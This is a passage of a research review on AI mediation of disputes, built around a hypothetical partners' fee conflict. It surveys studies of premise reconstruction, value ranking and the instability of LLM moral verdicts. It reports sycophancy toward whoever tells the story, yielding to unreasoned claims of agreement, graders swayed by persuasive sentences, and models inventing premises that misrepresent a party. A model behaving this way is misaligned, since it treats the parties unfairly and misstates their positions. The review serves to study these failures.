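| Line | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Facts alleged | Ben left and now has the firm's former clients (stated). How he got them (missing). | The clients chose him (implied). Who made the first approach (missing). |
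| Norm | A partner who leaves should not take on the firm's clients without paying for them (supplied). | A partner who leaves may work for any client who wants him (supplied). |
| Conclusion | Ben wronged the firm (stated, as "betrayed" and "stole"). | Ben did nothing wrong (implied). |
| Remedy | Ben should repay the firm (stated). The amount (missing). | Ben should pay nothing (implied). |

This format shows that Ben's calm reply is as incomplete as Ana's accusation. It also separates the wrong from the remedy, which may need its own norm. Pastor and Oostdijk let their annotators supply only one missing proposition per text, apart from common-sense ones. That rule keeps a reconstruction close to what the writer said, but it may be too strict for a complaint like Ana's.

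### Why checking the logic is not enough

Pastor and Oostdijk point out that the fourth step establishes almost nothing by itself, because anyone can make any argument valid by adding the premise "if these reasons are true, the conclusion is true." For example, "If Ben left and clients followed him, he must repay the firm" makes Ana's argument valid, but "If Ben left and clients followed him, he owes nothing" does the same for the opposite conclusion. The check can confirm that no step is missing without showing whether the party would accept the added premise.

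Pastor and Oostdijk therefore require the missing premise to fit a recognizable pattern of reasoning, or argumentation scheme. They call one of these patterns the argument from moral judgment:

- Action A is morally wrong.
- X did A.
- Therefore X acted wrongly and should be condemned.

One writer in their collection demands jail for whoever imposed a vaccine mandate, but leaves out the premise that imposing it was wrong.

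Even with these patterns to guide them, trained people often disagree about what is missing. Five annotators labeled 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 and immigration, with at least three reading each tweet. Their agreement on whether a tweet left out a premise or conclusion was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they also had to say which of the two was missing, agreement ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 across batches, depending mostly on who was on the team.

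These figures do not measure whether people who found a gap filled it in the same way. In one tweet, the writer was outraged that officials had used false data to recommend a COVID vaccine for children. One annotator supplied the premise that such conduct is an outrage and calls for action. Another supplied a much larger claim, that the officials were serving an agenda of control. A third thought the tweet had no missing premise of the relevant kind. If Ana's statement is similarly open to interpretation, two models could attribute quite different moral views to her.

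Asking Ana to approve the premise would help, but she might accept a well-written norm simply because it is in front of her. In the tweet project, two more people reviewed the finished annotations and could either choose one or write their own. They agreed with the annotators more often than the annotators agreed with each other, because choosing an existing reading is easier than producing one. The mediator could offer Ana several norms with different consequences, such as "partners should keep their agreements," "partners should not secretly court the firm's clients," and "a partner who leaves should never compete with the firm."

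### How well models supply missing premises

In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit*, Feng and Hunter had the language model DeepSeek v3.2 write one to three short statements connecting a premise to a claim. Other software translated all the sentences into logical formulas, treated phrases with similar meanings as equivalent, and checked whether the claim followed.

They used two existing datasets. ANLI contains pairs of events from short stories, with possible explanations of how one led to the other. ARCT contains arguments from debates, with candidate premises to complete them. For 250 items from each dataset, the table shows how often the software correctly found that the claim followed.

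| Premises added | ANLI | ARCT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 27.6% |
| The dataset's own | 52.0% | 29.2% |
| One step written by the model | 62.4% | 48.0% |
| Two steps | 66.0% | 49.6% |
| Three steps | 71.6% | 56.0% |

The model's premises clearly helped the software, but oddly, the datasets' own premises, which are supposed to be correct, hardly helped. This may be because the model's statements lead toward the claim in small steps, which gives the software more phrases to match. A premise can score well for this reason without being what the original arguer had in mind.

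In the same prompt, the researchers also told DeepSeek to write a second chain from the same premise, ending in a neutral or contradictory claim, because they needed counterexamples for the test. This matters for mediation because a model can produce reasoning from the same facts to whichever conclusion it is given.

*Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, makes this problem more visible. It used 420 pairs of statements from a collection of short argumentative texts. One statement supported the other in a third of the pairs, attacked it in another third, and was unrelated to it in the rest. The software identified the relation correctly in 42.6% of pairs with no added premises, 51.2% with one and 55.5% with four, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing.

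But before writing the premises, the model had been told whether the statement supported or attacked the claim, and it wrote none for the unrelated pairs. Part of the improvement therefore comes from premises written to fit a relation the model already knew. This is a reasonable way to study how to complete an argument whose direction is known, and a mediator's model also knows the direction, since Ana has already said that Ben should repay. Neither experiment measured how often the arguer would have recognized the added premise as their own.

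Software that only has to detect a missing premise also makes many mistakes. Pastor and Oostdijk trained a small language model on their tweets and tested it on 149 others. It found 71% of the tweets with something missing, but only 54% of the tweets it flagged were missing anything. Detection matters less in mediation, because nearly every submission leaves some norm unstated. The model did somewhat better when its training data kept the annotators' disagreements instead of replacing them with a majority vote, and this may be the more useful finding. A mediator could similarly keep two readings of Ana's complaint until she chooses between them.

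### How well models find values and demands

The Moralization Corpus, the collection of German passages annotated for values, demands and roles, tests other parts of the task. Becker and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructions of varying detail. They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds. A perfect score is 1.

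When asked whether a passage moralized at all, models given only a basic instruction scored between 0.36 and 0.63, averaged over the two possible answers. A detailed definition helped most, and the best combination of model and instruction reached 0.78. Adding examples or asking for an explanation did not consistently help. Of the 150 passages that people also labeled, the models found moralizing in 59% and experts in 38%. Some false alarms came from ordinary uses of words such as "duty" and "right", while others were borderline cases that reasonable people could label either way.

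The models were much better at stating what a writer wanted than at marking the words that expressed a value.

| Part extracted | Result |
|---|---|
| Moral values, exact match | F1 of 0.20 at most |
| Moral values, with credit for partial overlap | F1 of 0.22 at most |
| People and groups, with their roles, exact match | F1 of 0.20 to 0.28 |
| Demands, rated by people for correctness | 4.27 out of 5 on average |

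The scoring explains some of this difference, since people judged whether a demand had the right meaning, while a value had to match the annotators' wording and category. Implied demands received about the same ratings as explicit ones. But the ratings cover only passages that contain moralizing, so they don't show how often a model invents a demand where there is none. The five models are also small or old by current standards. Still, the results suggest that a mediator can rely more on a model's statement of the demand than on its list of values.

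ValueEval, a 2023 competition, set the related task of sorting arguments into 20 categories of human values. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) describes the 9,324 arguments, which come from sources such as religious texts, newspaper editorials and political discussions. Three crowdworkers annotated each argument for 54 more specific values. In *Rudolf Christoph Eucken at SemEval-2023 Task 4*, Saha and Srihari (2023) combined three models and reached an F1 of 0.48 on the main test set, though other teams may have scored higher. Another entry, *Epicurus at SemEval-2023 Task 4* (2023), added precise definitions of the values to the model's training, on the premise that values are too subjective to identify without them.

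Even a perfect classifier would leave most of the mediator's work undone, because it would only name a value. The mediator would still have to turn that value into a norm that specifies who owes what to whom, and when.

### When the outcome depends on ranking values

After the mediator writes out both arguments, Ben may agree that loyalty between partners matters, and Ana may agree that people should be free to choose whom they work with. They can still disagree about which matters more here.

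Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, developed a formal model of such disagreements. One of his examples is a debate about income tax, where one person wants to raise it for the sake of equality and the other opposes this because enterprise deserves its reward. Each can accept the other's reason and still rank their own value higher. The framework has five parts:

VAF = ⟨AR, attacks, V, val, valpref⟩

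AR is a set of arguments, and "attacks" lists which arguments attack which. V is a set of values, and val gives each argument the value it promotes or protects. The last part, valpref, records which values take priority over which. Later work calls such a ranking an audience, because different listeners may rank the values differently. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) requires an audience to cover every pair of values.

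An attack does not always succeed. Argument A defeats argument B only if

attacks(A, B) and not valpref(val(B), val(A)).

An attack fails if the attacked argument's value ranks higher than the attacking argument's. The method in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) amounts to drawing arguments as points and attacks as arrows, then deleting the arrows that fail. The audience then accepts a set of arguments in which no member defeats another, and any outside argument that defeats a member is itself defeated by some member. The set must also be as large as possible.

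Ana and Ben's dispute can start with two arguments that attack each other.

- A (loyalty): Ben should repay the firm, because a partner should not profit from leaving with its clients.
- B (liberty): Ben owes nothing, because he and the clients are free to work with whom they like.

If loyalty ranks above liberty, B's attack on A fails and A's attack on B succeeds, so Ana wins. If liberty ranks higher, Ben wins. Without any ranking, each argument defeats the other, and the framework gives no reason to choose between them.

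New arguments can change whether the ranking matters. Suppose Ana adds argument C, that Ben freely signed a contract not to solicit the firm's clients and then solicited them. C also rests on liberty, because it appeals to Ben's free choice to limit what he could do. C attacks B, and the attack succeeds under either ranking because both arguments rest on the same value. Ben may then answer with D, evidence that the clients called him first and he solicited nobody. D is a factual argument, and Bench-Capon lets factual arguments defeat any argument they attack, whatever its value.

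| Arguments presented | Accepted if loyalty ranks higher | Accepted if liberty ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A: Ben repays | B: Ben owes nothing |
| A, B and C | A and C: Ben repays | A and C: Ben repays |
| A, B, C and D | A and D: Ben repays | B and D: Ben owes nothing |

Once Ana adds C, she wins even with an audience that ranks liberty above loyalty. Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if it is accepted under every ranking of values, and subjectively acceptable if it is accepted only under some. A is objectively acceptable in the middle row and only subjectively acceptable in the other two. A mediator should find out what the contract says and who approached whom before asking whether loyalty outranks liberty, because those facts may settle the dispute under either ranking.

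In Bench-Capon's main example, a fact about one person's health likewise determines whether anyone has to compare life with property. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin by accident and saves his life by taking some from the house of Carla, who is out. If Carla is also diabetic, taking her insulin puts her life at risk, and Bench-Capon concludes that Hal may take it only if he replaces it, regardless of whether life or property ranks higher. If Carla does not need the insulin, whether he must compensate her depends on which ranks higher.

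The framework assigns each argument a single value, so the mediator would have to split Ana's appeal to loyalty, ownership and fairness into separate arguments. It also can't represent how strongly a value is at stake. If loyalty ranks first, a slight disloyalty outweighs a serious restriction on Ben's freedom, and the framework gives no basis for concluding that he should pay half.

Ranking values doesn't help if both sides appeal to the same one, as Ana and Ben would if they argued only about fairness, because each argument then defeats the other under every ranking. Bench-Capon regards this as a dilemma with no rational basis for a choice. *Algorithms and Complexity Results* rules out such loops by definition, although two people who both believe in fairness can easily get into one.

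When the outcome does depend on how the values are ranked, extracting premises cannot supply the ranking. Neither Ana nor Ben has written that one value matters more than the other, and if they did, they would probably disagree. In arbitration, the law or the contract may settle the priority. In mediation, the parties could discuss it, but a weighing model that proposes terms without asking them may apply its own hidden ranking.

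### Asking the parties what they value

An interview could replace some of this guessing. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes one, though its purpose was to collect values from the public to guide how AI models behave. The paper defines a value as something a person attends to when making choices and cares about for more than practical reasons. When someone picks a restaurant for meeting an old friend, checking that it is open is a practical concern, but looking for a place that allows an intimate conversation reflects a value.

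Their GPT-4 chatbot asked people how an AI should respond to a difficult request, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. If a person answered with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot could ask what good the rule was meant to protect. It could also ask about a time when the person had lived by the value, or about someone they admired for it. It then wrote a "values card", a short description of what the person attends to, which they could edit. Of 500 Americans, 97% ended up with a card, including people who had started with a slogan like "Abortion is murder".

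The researchers next looked for an order among the values. GPT-4 wrote stories about someone who moved from one value to another in a particular situation, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers linked the two values. The links formed what they call a moral graph, with 85 values and 100 links. In the final survey, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value was placed fairly.

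This method comes closer to ranking values than extraction does, and the ranking can vary with the situation. People might put loyalty first when a partner is ill and liberty first when a partner wants to retire. Another aim is to find values that balance two others. For Ana and Ben, that might be leaving openly, with enough notice for the firm to try to keep its clients.

If the mediator asked Ana about times when loyalty had mattered to her, she might say that she always told Ben about job offers before answering them. The mediator would then have reason to think her complaint is about secrecy, not competition. That would rule out the harsh norm that nobody who leaves may ever compete, which a model might otherwise attribute to her.

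However, a values card describes how Ana makes her own choices. "I care about openness between partners" is no longer an accusation against Ben, so the card could leave out her complaint, just as a restatement about her needs would. The mediator would also have to ask whether Ben owed her that openness and what he should do if he failed to give it.

Klingefjord and colleagues also say that their method does not suit conflicts that are fundamentally about power, where one side can win only if the other loses. A dispute over fees may be such a conflict. The study's participants had no money at stake, whereas Ana has a reason to describe whichever value supports repayment. The researchers did not design the process to withstand people who answer in bad faith. Persuasive stories may also have swayed the vote, because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change of values look like a gain in wisdom. If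 a mediator used such stories, the model that wrote them could shape the ranking.

The mediator can make the interview harder to exploit by reversing the roles. It could ask Ana what she would owe the firm if she had left and the clients had followed her, and ask Ben what he would expect if he had stayed. If Ana says she would owe nothing, she does not hold the norm her argument depends on.

### Premises that misrepresent the party

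A model that has to complete Ana's argument may attribute a premise to her that she never held. "A partner who leaves may never work for the firm's clients" makes her conclusion follow, but it is so strict that Ben can easily refute it, and he would then have defeated a position that is not hers. Pastor and Oostdijk cite a warning by Douglas Walton and colleagues that anyone who fills in another person's argument risks creating a straw man. To test the premise, the mediator can apply it to other cases and ask Ana whether she accepts the results. If she doesn't think that a junior designer who quit should turn away a former client, for example, the premise is too broad, and the model should narrow it or leave the line blank.

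The opposite error is to make a weak argument stronger than it was. In Feng and Hunter's follow-up, one text argues that landfills are a bad way to handle trash because they smell. The model's single added premise, that odor is a negative environmental impact, was modest. Its longer chain went from odor to poor decomposition, then to harmful gases, air pollution, damage to human health and inadequate waste management. This turned a complaint about smell into an argument about public health, with several factual claims that the text's author never made.

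Reading Ana charitably could have a similar effect. From "stole our clients", a model might infer that Ben broke a contract, approached clients in secret and caused a measurable loss. Ben would then have to answer a much stronger case than the one she submitted. The mediator can check for this by deleting every line marked as supplied by the model and seeing how much of the argument is left. If only the norm is missing, the reconstruction has probably clarified her case. If the main factual allegations are missing too, the model has invented a case for her, and the mediator should ask her about those allegations before treating them as hers. The mediator should treat Ben's reply the same way, because completing one side's argument more generously gives that side an advantage.

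A reconstruction can also give a moral label more standing than it had in the original. The argument from moral judgment makes this easy:

- Betraying one's firm is wrong.
- Ben betrayed his firm.
- Therefore Ben acted wrongly.

The argument is valid, and nobody is likely to deny the first line, because "betraying" already implies wrongdoing. But the second line now looks like a fact, though Ana has given no grounds for it. A weighing model might give more weight to a numbered premise than to the same word in an angry partner's letter. Pastor and Oostdijk's guidelines exclude circular arguments, but this one could pass as an ordinary use of the scheme.

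A norm that nobody could reasonably reject is therefore a warning sign. The mediator can apply the unpacking test to each line, replacing the label with the conditions that would make it true. The norm might become "a partner should not court the firm's clients while hiding it from the other partners," and the second line "Ben did this." Ben can now dispute the norm, and emails or phone records could show whether the second line is true. The new wording would also make clear that Ana has not yet accused Ben of doing this.

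Ben's "right to earn a living" also needs to be restated as explicit premises. If the model does this for "betrayed" but not for "right", the mediator will compare Ana's unproven allegation with what looks like an established right.

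## How wording and moral claims move a model's verdict

A rewriter that changes Ana's words does her no harm if the weighing model reaches the same judgment either way. A verdict flip is a change in a model's judgment when the wording changes but the underlying conflict does not. Researchers have recorded many changes in models' verdicts, but not all of them are flips in this sense. Suppose a model blames Ben more after reading a new version of Ana's submission. There are three possible explanations:

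- New evidence: Ana has added that Ben had lunch with the firm's biggest client while he was still a partner. The model ought to take this into account.
- A credibility cue: Ana has added that everyone in the trade thinks Ben behaved badly. This gives no details of what he did, but it may make her account more believable.
- Mere wording: the new version reports the same events and the same accusation, but calls her "Ana" instead of "I".

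A change in verdict is clearly an error only when wording alone caused it. Models sometimes give different verdicts when given the same text twice, so researchers need to know how often that happens before they can attribute a change to the wording.

### Everyday conflicts rewritten eleven ways

To measure this, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The model Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in eleven ways. Three were surface edits, such as changing the weather or removing a background sentence. Six added a persuasion cue, usually one sentence, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted." The other two varied the viewpoint. One kept the story in the first person but removed the forum's slang and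 ended with "Am I at fault?", and the other retold the story in the third person about "the main person".

Four other models then judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or whether more information was needed. The researchers compared the models' 129,156 judgments of rewritten posts with each model's most common verdict over three readings of the original. Two people checked 100 of the rewrites and judged that all preserved the core conflict.

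| Model | Disagreed with itself over three readings of the original | Changed verdict after surface edits | After persuasion cues | After changes of viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

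Surface edits changed verdicts about as often as expected by chance, and persuasion cues only slightly more often. Changing the viewpoint had a much larger effect on every model. Across all the rewrites, 58% of the changed verdicts moved the narrator from blamed to cleared or the reverse, so most changes would matter to the people involved. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent.

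The models' verdicts changed most often on conflicts that were unclear to begin with. Verdicts against the other party changed in only 8.9% of cases, while verdicts that no one was at fault changed in 54.0%, or 30.2% according to another passage of the paper. Verdicts were also more likely to change on posts where a model had given inconsistent verdicts. The paper gives this correlation as 0.23 to 0.49 in its results but 0.37 to 0.71 in its summary. Ana's choice of words may hardly matter if Ben plainly broke a written promise, but it could matter a good deal if the contract is vague and nobody knows who called whom.

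### A neutral retelling can change the outcome

The third-person rewrites are the part of this experiment most similar to an AI mediator's rewriting. Gemini was prompted to retell the conflict in "clear and neutral language" without changing activities, settings or relationships. These rewrites changed 27.3% of verdicts, more than any of the sentences designed to persuade. A rewriter could therefore change who wins a dispute even when it works as intended, keeping the events the same and adding no arguments.

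It is less clear how much of this comes from the viewpoint, because the question changed too. The models judged whether the writer was "the asshole" in the original posts but whether the main person was "at fault" in the third-person versions, and someone can be at fault for a small mistake without deserving the insult. The first-person rewrites also came with new answer options, and they changed 21.3% of verdicts while keeping the narrator as "I". Switching to the third person may therefore account for only a small part of the effect.

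Other results support this suspicion. On a smaller set of posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed only the instructions. Asking models to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions into the system message, where developers usually put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. The researchers had deliberately included many unclear cases, so these figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary posts. Four models that reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions changed.

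A mediation system would usually change the text and the question together. If the rewriter changes Ana's "I" to "Ana", the designer also has to ask the weighing model about Ana and Ben instead of "the writer". The combined effect is what matters, and a designer who tests only the rewriter could miss much of it.

The type of answer matters even more than its order. When the researchers gave the models a post with no instructions, the models mostly offered advice, which another model sorted into verdicts. The share of replies that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and about a fifth gave no verdict. A mediator told to help the parties settle may also tend to give advice rather than judge, so it might never tell Ben that he did anything wrong, whether or not Ana writes "betrayed".

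### Statements that backfire

In one of the persuasion cues, the narrator insists on their own innocence. In one post, a man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which had given her severe anxiety before. Three of the four models assigned no fault to anyone. After the rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four assigned fault to him, and Claude described him as "paternalistic".

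Across all the posts, this kind of self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. A statement that other people thought the narrator was wrong raised it by 4.3 points. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defense as suspicious.

That explanation is about credibility, but a model may instead have been responding to changes in the evidence. The prompt told Gemini to remove any sentence that contradicted the new one, and in one post it deleted "I felt bad for blowing up." Remorse may affect how much blame someone deserves, so a model that judged this narrator more harshly may have been responding to its absence. Another cue, "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", adds evidence, since a habit of overreacting is a fact about the narrator. The tea example has less of this problem, although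 the man's question had shown some doubt.

The added sentences also gave no reasons, so the result may not apply to Ben's appeal to his right to earn a living, which is a fuller defense than "I did nothing wrong". But if he also indignantly asserts his innocence, a rewriter that leaves that out might help him.

Longer statements can also backfire. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested 20 models as jurors. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 criminal cases with arguable verdicts, and a practicing lawyer reviewed them. Each case had two possible defendants with different backgrounds, each with a statement of about 15 sentences that appealed for sympathy, justified the act, expressed remorse or combined these. Each model played 12 jurors with political views from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and gave each juror's verdict with and without the statement. Wu reports 432,000 decisions,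 although the design as described would produce 480,000.

An expert scored the severity of every possible verdict from 0 (not guilty) to 15. The effect of a statement is then:

effect = severity without the statement − severity with it

The statements left 68% to 86% of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model. On average, they made 15 of the 20 models harsher on the defendant. Claude Opus 4.6 became harsher in 14% of cases and more lenient in 8%, while Gemini 3 Flash became more lenient in 15% and harsher in 5%. The average changes were small, from 0.59 points harsher to 0.55 points more lenient, and some individual changes may have been due to chance.

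The jurors' explanations give some idea of why statements failed. Some treated an apology as an admission, and others thought that a moving speech did not fit the evidence. Wu examined these factors with a regression:

effect = α + β₁z(p) + β₂z(q) + β₃z(M)

Here p is the emotional strength of the statement and q its remorse, both rated from 1 to 5. M measures how well the defendant's background suits the juror's politics. It is the product of two scores, one for the juror's politics and one for the side the defendant's background is likely to appeal to, each running from −5 for strongly conservative to +5 for strongly liberal. A juror at +4 and a defendant at +3 give a match of 12, while a juror at −4 with the same defendant gives −12. The function z puts the three measures on a common scale.

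Emotional strength helped defendants with some models and hurt them with others, and remorse made no clear difference for half of the models. A good match helped with most models and never significantly hurt. This suggests that who Ana seems to be could matter more than how movingly she writes, although an AI mediator does not normally play a conservative or a liberal.

Twelve Americans without legal training judged 25 of the cases, and the statements affected them much as they affected the models. They kept 70% of their verdicts, made 17% of them harsher and 13% more lenient.

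Wu's design cannot separate the three explanations, because a statement contains factual claims as well as emotional wording. In one example, a woman accused of killing her partner says that he came at her with a bottle. If the claim is true, a juror who then acquits her has learned something new. In another, a juror changed its verdict to not guilty after a defendant said she had feared retaliation against her family. Removing every emotional word would leave these claims in place. The harsher verdicts could also have any of the three causes, since a speech can reveal a damaging fact, sound insincere or use unfortunate words.

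### Endorsement without evidence

A party can try to look credible by saying that others agree. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested how nine models respond to such claims. They asked the models 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two possible answers, then repeated the questions with a nudge claiming that experts or most people favored one answer. Some nudges supported the correct answer and others the wrong one, but none gave reasons. For the moral questions, "correct" meant the answer given by the benchmark the questions came from.

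The researchers compared two rates. The beneficial rate is how often a model corrected a wrong answer after a helpful nudge, and the harmful rate is how often it gave up a correct answer after a misleading one. Their ratio is the compliance asymmetry:

A = beneficial rate ÷ harmful rate

A model that can tell good advice from bad should follow helpful nudges much more often than misleading ones, so the ratio of the two rates should be well above 1. On factual questions, GPT-4o followed 20.9% of helpful nudges and 6.4% of misleading ones, a ratio of about 3.3. Across all nine models, the ratio averaged 1.58 on factual questions but 1.04 on moral ones, where the models followed about 37% of nudges in either direction.

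The models answered only 50.3% of the moral questions correctly before any nudge, which is no better than guessing. A model that cannot identify the right answer has no way to identify which nudge is helpful. The equal rates may therefore reflect the models' poor performance on this benchmark more than a weakness specific to moral judgment. The result still shows that claims of agreement can change moral answers without adding any reasons.

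Telling the models to ignore what others thought cut the rate at which they followed nudges on moral questions to about 17%, for both good and bad nudges. Kim and Flanigan regard this as a failure because the models also lost helpful corrections. In a dispute like Ana's, that loss may be acceptable, since "Everyone agrees with me" gives the mediator no reason to side with her, and Ben could say it too. Asking the models to reason step by step made things worse, raising both rates to about 51%.

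Mathematics provides a cleaner test, because persuasive words add no evidence that a wrong answer is right. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive sentences to faulty solutions and asked 14 models to grade them. The additions often raised the scores, by up to 8% on average, and larger models were not much more resistant.

Appeals to pity were the least effective. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) likewise found that appeals to emotion were the weakest way to change a model's judgment. If this holds for disputes, a rewriter that mainly removes emotional language is removing something models already resist fairly well, and a calm claim that an expert has approved Ana's account might sway them more.

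### Siding with whoever tells the story

Posts on the Reddit forum give a model only the narrator's side, as Ana's submission would by itself. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark by Myra Cheng and colleagues, tests how far this leads models to side with the narrator. When the forum had judged the narrator to be at fault, models did not fault the narrator in 42% of cases on average. The benchmark also pairs some posts with a version told by the other person in the conflict. According to van Nuenen and Sachdeva, models supported both narrators in nearly half of these cases.

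More recent models still do this. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave 1,000 such pairs to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry at their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner, while the mother describes "a much-needed night with my coworkers". One model cleared whichever of them told the story.

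The rate depends heavily on how people access the model. DeepSeek's model cleared both narrators in 43% of pairs through its consumer app and in 82.3% through its developer interface. On the study's other measures, such as softening criticism, the four companies' apps were generally more accommodating than their developer interfaces. A designer who tests a mediator through only one of these routes could badly misjudge how it behaves through the other.

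These figures may overstate the problem somewhat. The models could answer only that the narrator was or was not in the wrong, so a model could find neither person at fault only by clearing both narrators. The two versions also differ in more than the narrator. "Drinks at a sports bar" and "a much-needed night" describe different aspects of the same evening, and each gives a reader some reason to sympathize with its writer.

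Training a model to argue better does not seem to make it much less likely to side with whoever is telling the story. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model to write better moral arguments, using the model's own judgments of which arguments were good. Afterwards, reordering the options changed its verdict much less often, with the rate on hard dilemmas falling from 14.3% to 6.6%. But it still sided with both narrators in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before, and it accepted the user's description of the situation slightly more often.

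Showing the untrained model four worked examples had a stronger effect, and it then sided with both narrators only 26.8% of the time. But it also accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts, up from 5.2%. A mediator could similarly refuse to side with Ana and still assume that the clients were "ours".

Besides removing rhetoric, rewriting submissions may correct for a model's bias toward people who speak for themselves. Suppose Ana writes her own submission and says "I", while Ben's lawyer writes about "my client". A model with this bias would give Ana an unfair advantage, which retelling both submissions in the third person would remove. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) found a similar difference in conflicts between teachers and students, where models took the narrator's side in four of nine first-person prompts and none of nine third-person ones. With only nine prompts of each kind, this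 result shows only that the idea is plausible.

The third-person rewrites in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment fit the idea only loosely. Of the verdicts that reversed after a change of viewpoint, 1,852 moved toward blaming the narrator and 1,254 toward clearing them. But most of the original verdicts had cleared the narrator, so more of them could move toward blame. A reversal also doesn't show by itself which verdict was better, and if the original verdicts were too lenient toward narrators, some of these reversals were improvements.

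Conversation may increase the partiality. In *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), seven older open-weight models predicted the forum's verdicts either by reading a post as it unfolded or by talking with a simulated user who supplied the same information. Talking with the user made the models more favorable to that user. An AI mediator that interviews each party privately, as Dyspute.ai's does, holds this kind of conversation. The bias might cancel out if both parties talk for the same length of time, but Ben may prefer to send only three sentences.

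### Moral words and the wording of the question

None of these experiments isolates moral vocabulary such as "betrayed" or "unfair". Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, come closer by comparing moral words with verdicts in six languages. They translated moral dilemmas, asked 13 models whether the act in each was permissible, and used a dictionary to score how strongly each text's words suggested care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity. The analysis covered 264,897 decisions.

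The associations varied by language. In English, Chinese and Russian, models were more likely to permit an act when the text contained more wording about care and fairness, and less likely when it contained more about loyalty. In Hindi, models were more likely to permit an act when the text contained more wording about loyalty, and in Spanish, they were less likely to do so when it contained more about fairness. Taken at face value, this would mean Ana's appeal to loyalty could work differently depending on the language she writes in.

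The study does not show that moral words caused any of the verdicts, because it did not change the moral words in a story and ask for a new verdict. Stories with more loyalty words are often about different acts from stories with fewer, and the acts may explain the verdicts. The five scores also record which value a word concerns but not whether it praises or condemns, so "loyal" and "betray" can both count as loyalty language. The results are still a reason to test mediators in every language they serve.

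The effect of wording is easier to isolate. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas and asked whether they agreed with a proposal, such as "The hospital should override the refusal," or with its negative, "The hospital should not override the refusal." A model that agrees with one should disagree with the other.

In 24% of cases, four small models agreed that the person in the dilemma should act. In 77%, they rejected the statement that the person should not act, probably because they tended to reject whatever proposal they read. People who read a sample of the answers confirmed that the models were inconsistent, but found that counting only "agree" and "disagree" exaggerated how often a model endorsed an act, since rejecting "should not" can mean merely that the act is allowed. Most of the commercial models were more consistent, although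 agreement among the models fell from 73% for the positive version to 59% for the negative one.

A weighing model with this weakness might reject both "Ben should repay the firm" and "Ben should not repay the firm." The designer's choice between the two statements would then decide the case, and neither party would see that choice.

The wording of a question can also determine what "fair" means. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) asked models whether divisions of goods were fair. When a model was told only its own share, it mostly checked whether that share was at least an equal part of the total. When the question invited a comparison with others, the model usually reasoned about its own payoff, unless the division left nobody envying anyone else. Ana has not said what would make a division of the fees fair, so the way a system phrases the question could supply a standard for her.

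### Telling the explanations apart

A researcher can separate the three explanations only by keeping the facts fixed and varying one thing at a time. The table compares how fully each design does this.

| Study | What varies | What could explain a changed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elkins and Chun | "Should" or "should not" in the question | Mere wording |
| Hwang and colleagues | Persuasive sentences in a wrong solution | A credibility cue or mere wording |
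| Kim and Flanigan | A claim that experts or most people agree | A credibility cue |
| Samanta and colleagues | A neutral, conceding or defensive style | A credibility cue or mere wording |
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva, viewpoint | Viewpoint and the question | Mere wording, in the story or the question |
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva, persuasion cues | One sentence about the narrator, other people's opinions or a past pattern | Any of the three |
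| *ELEPHANT*, paired stories | The narrator, and with it the choice of details | Any of the three |
| Wu | The presence of a whole statement | Any of the three |
| Farid and colleagues | The whole dilemma, including its moral words | Differences between the acts, or any of the three |

Samanta and colleagues' design best matches a mediator's problem. They have a model retell a plain account of a conflict in a neutral, conceding or defensive style. The forum's verdict depends on the facts, so a model should predict the same verdict for all three. The style did not seem to change the final predictions much, though defensive users received more sympathy in the conversation. That is mildly reassuring, but the models were small or old, and a concession can still make someone seem more honest. The styles also concern how people defend their own conduct, whereas Ana is accusing someone else.

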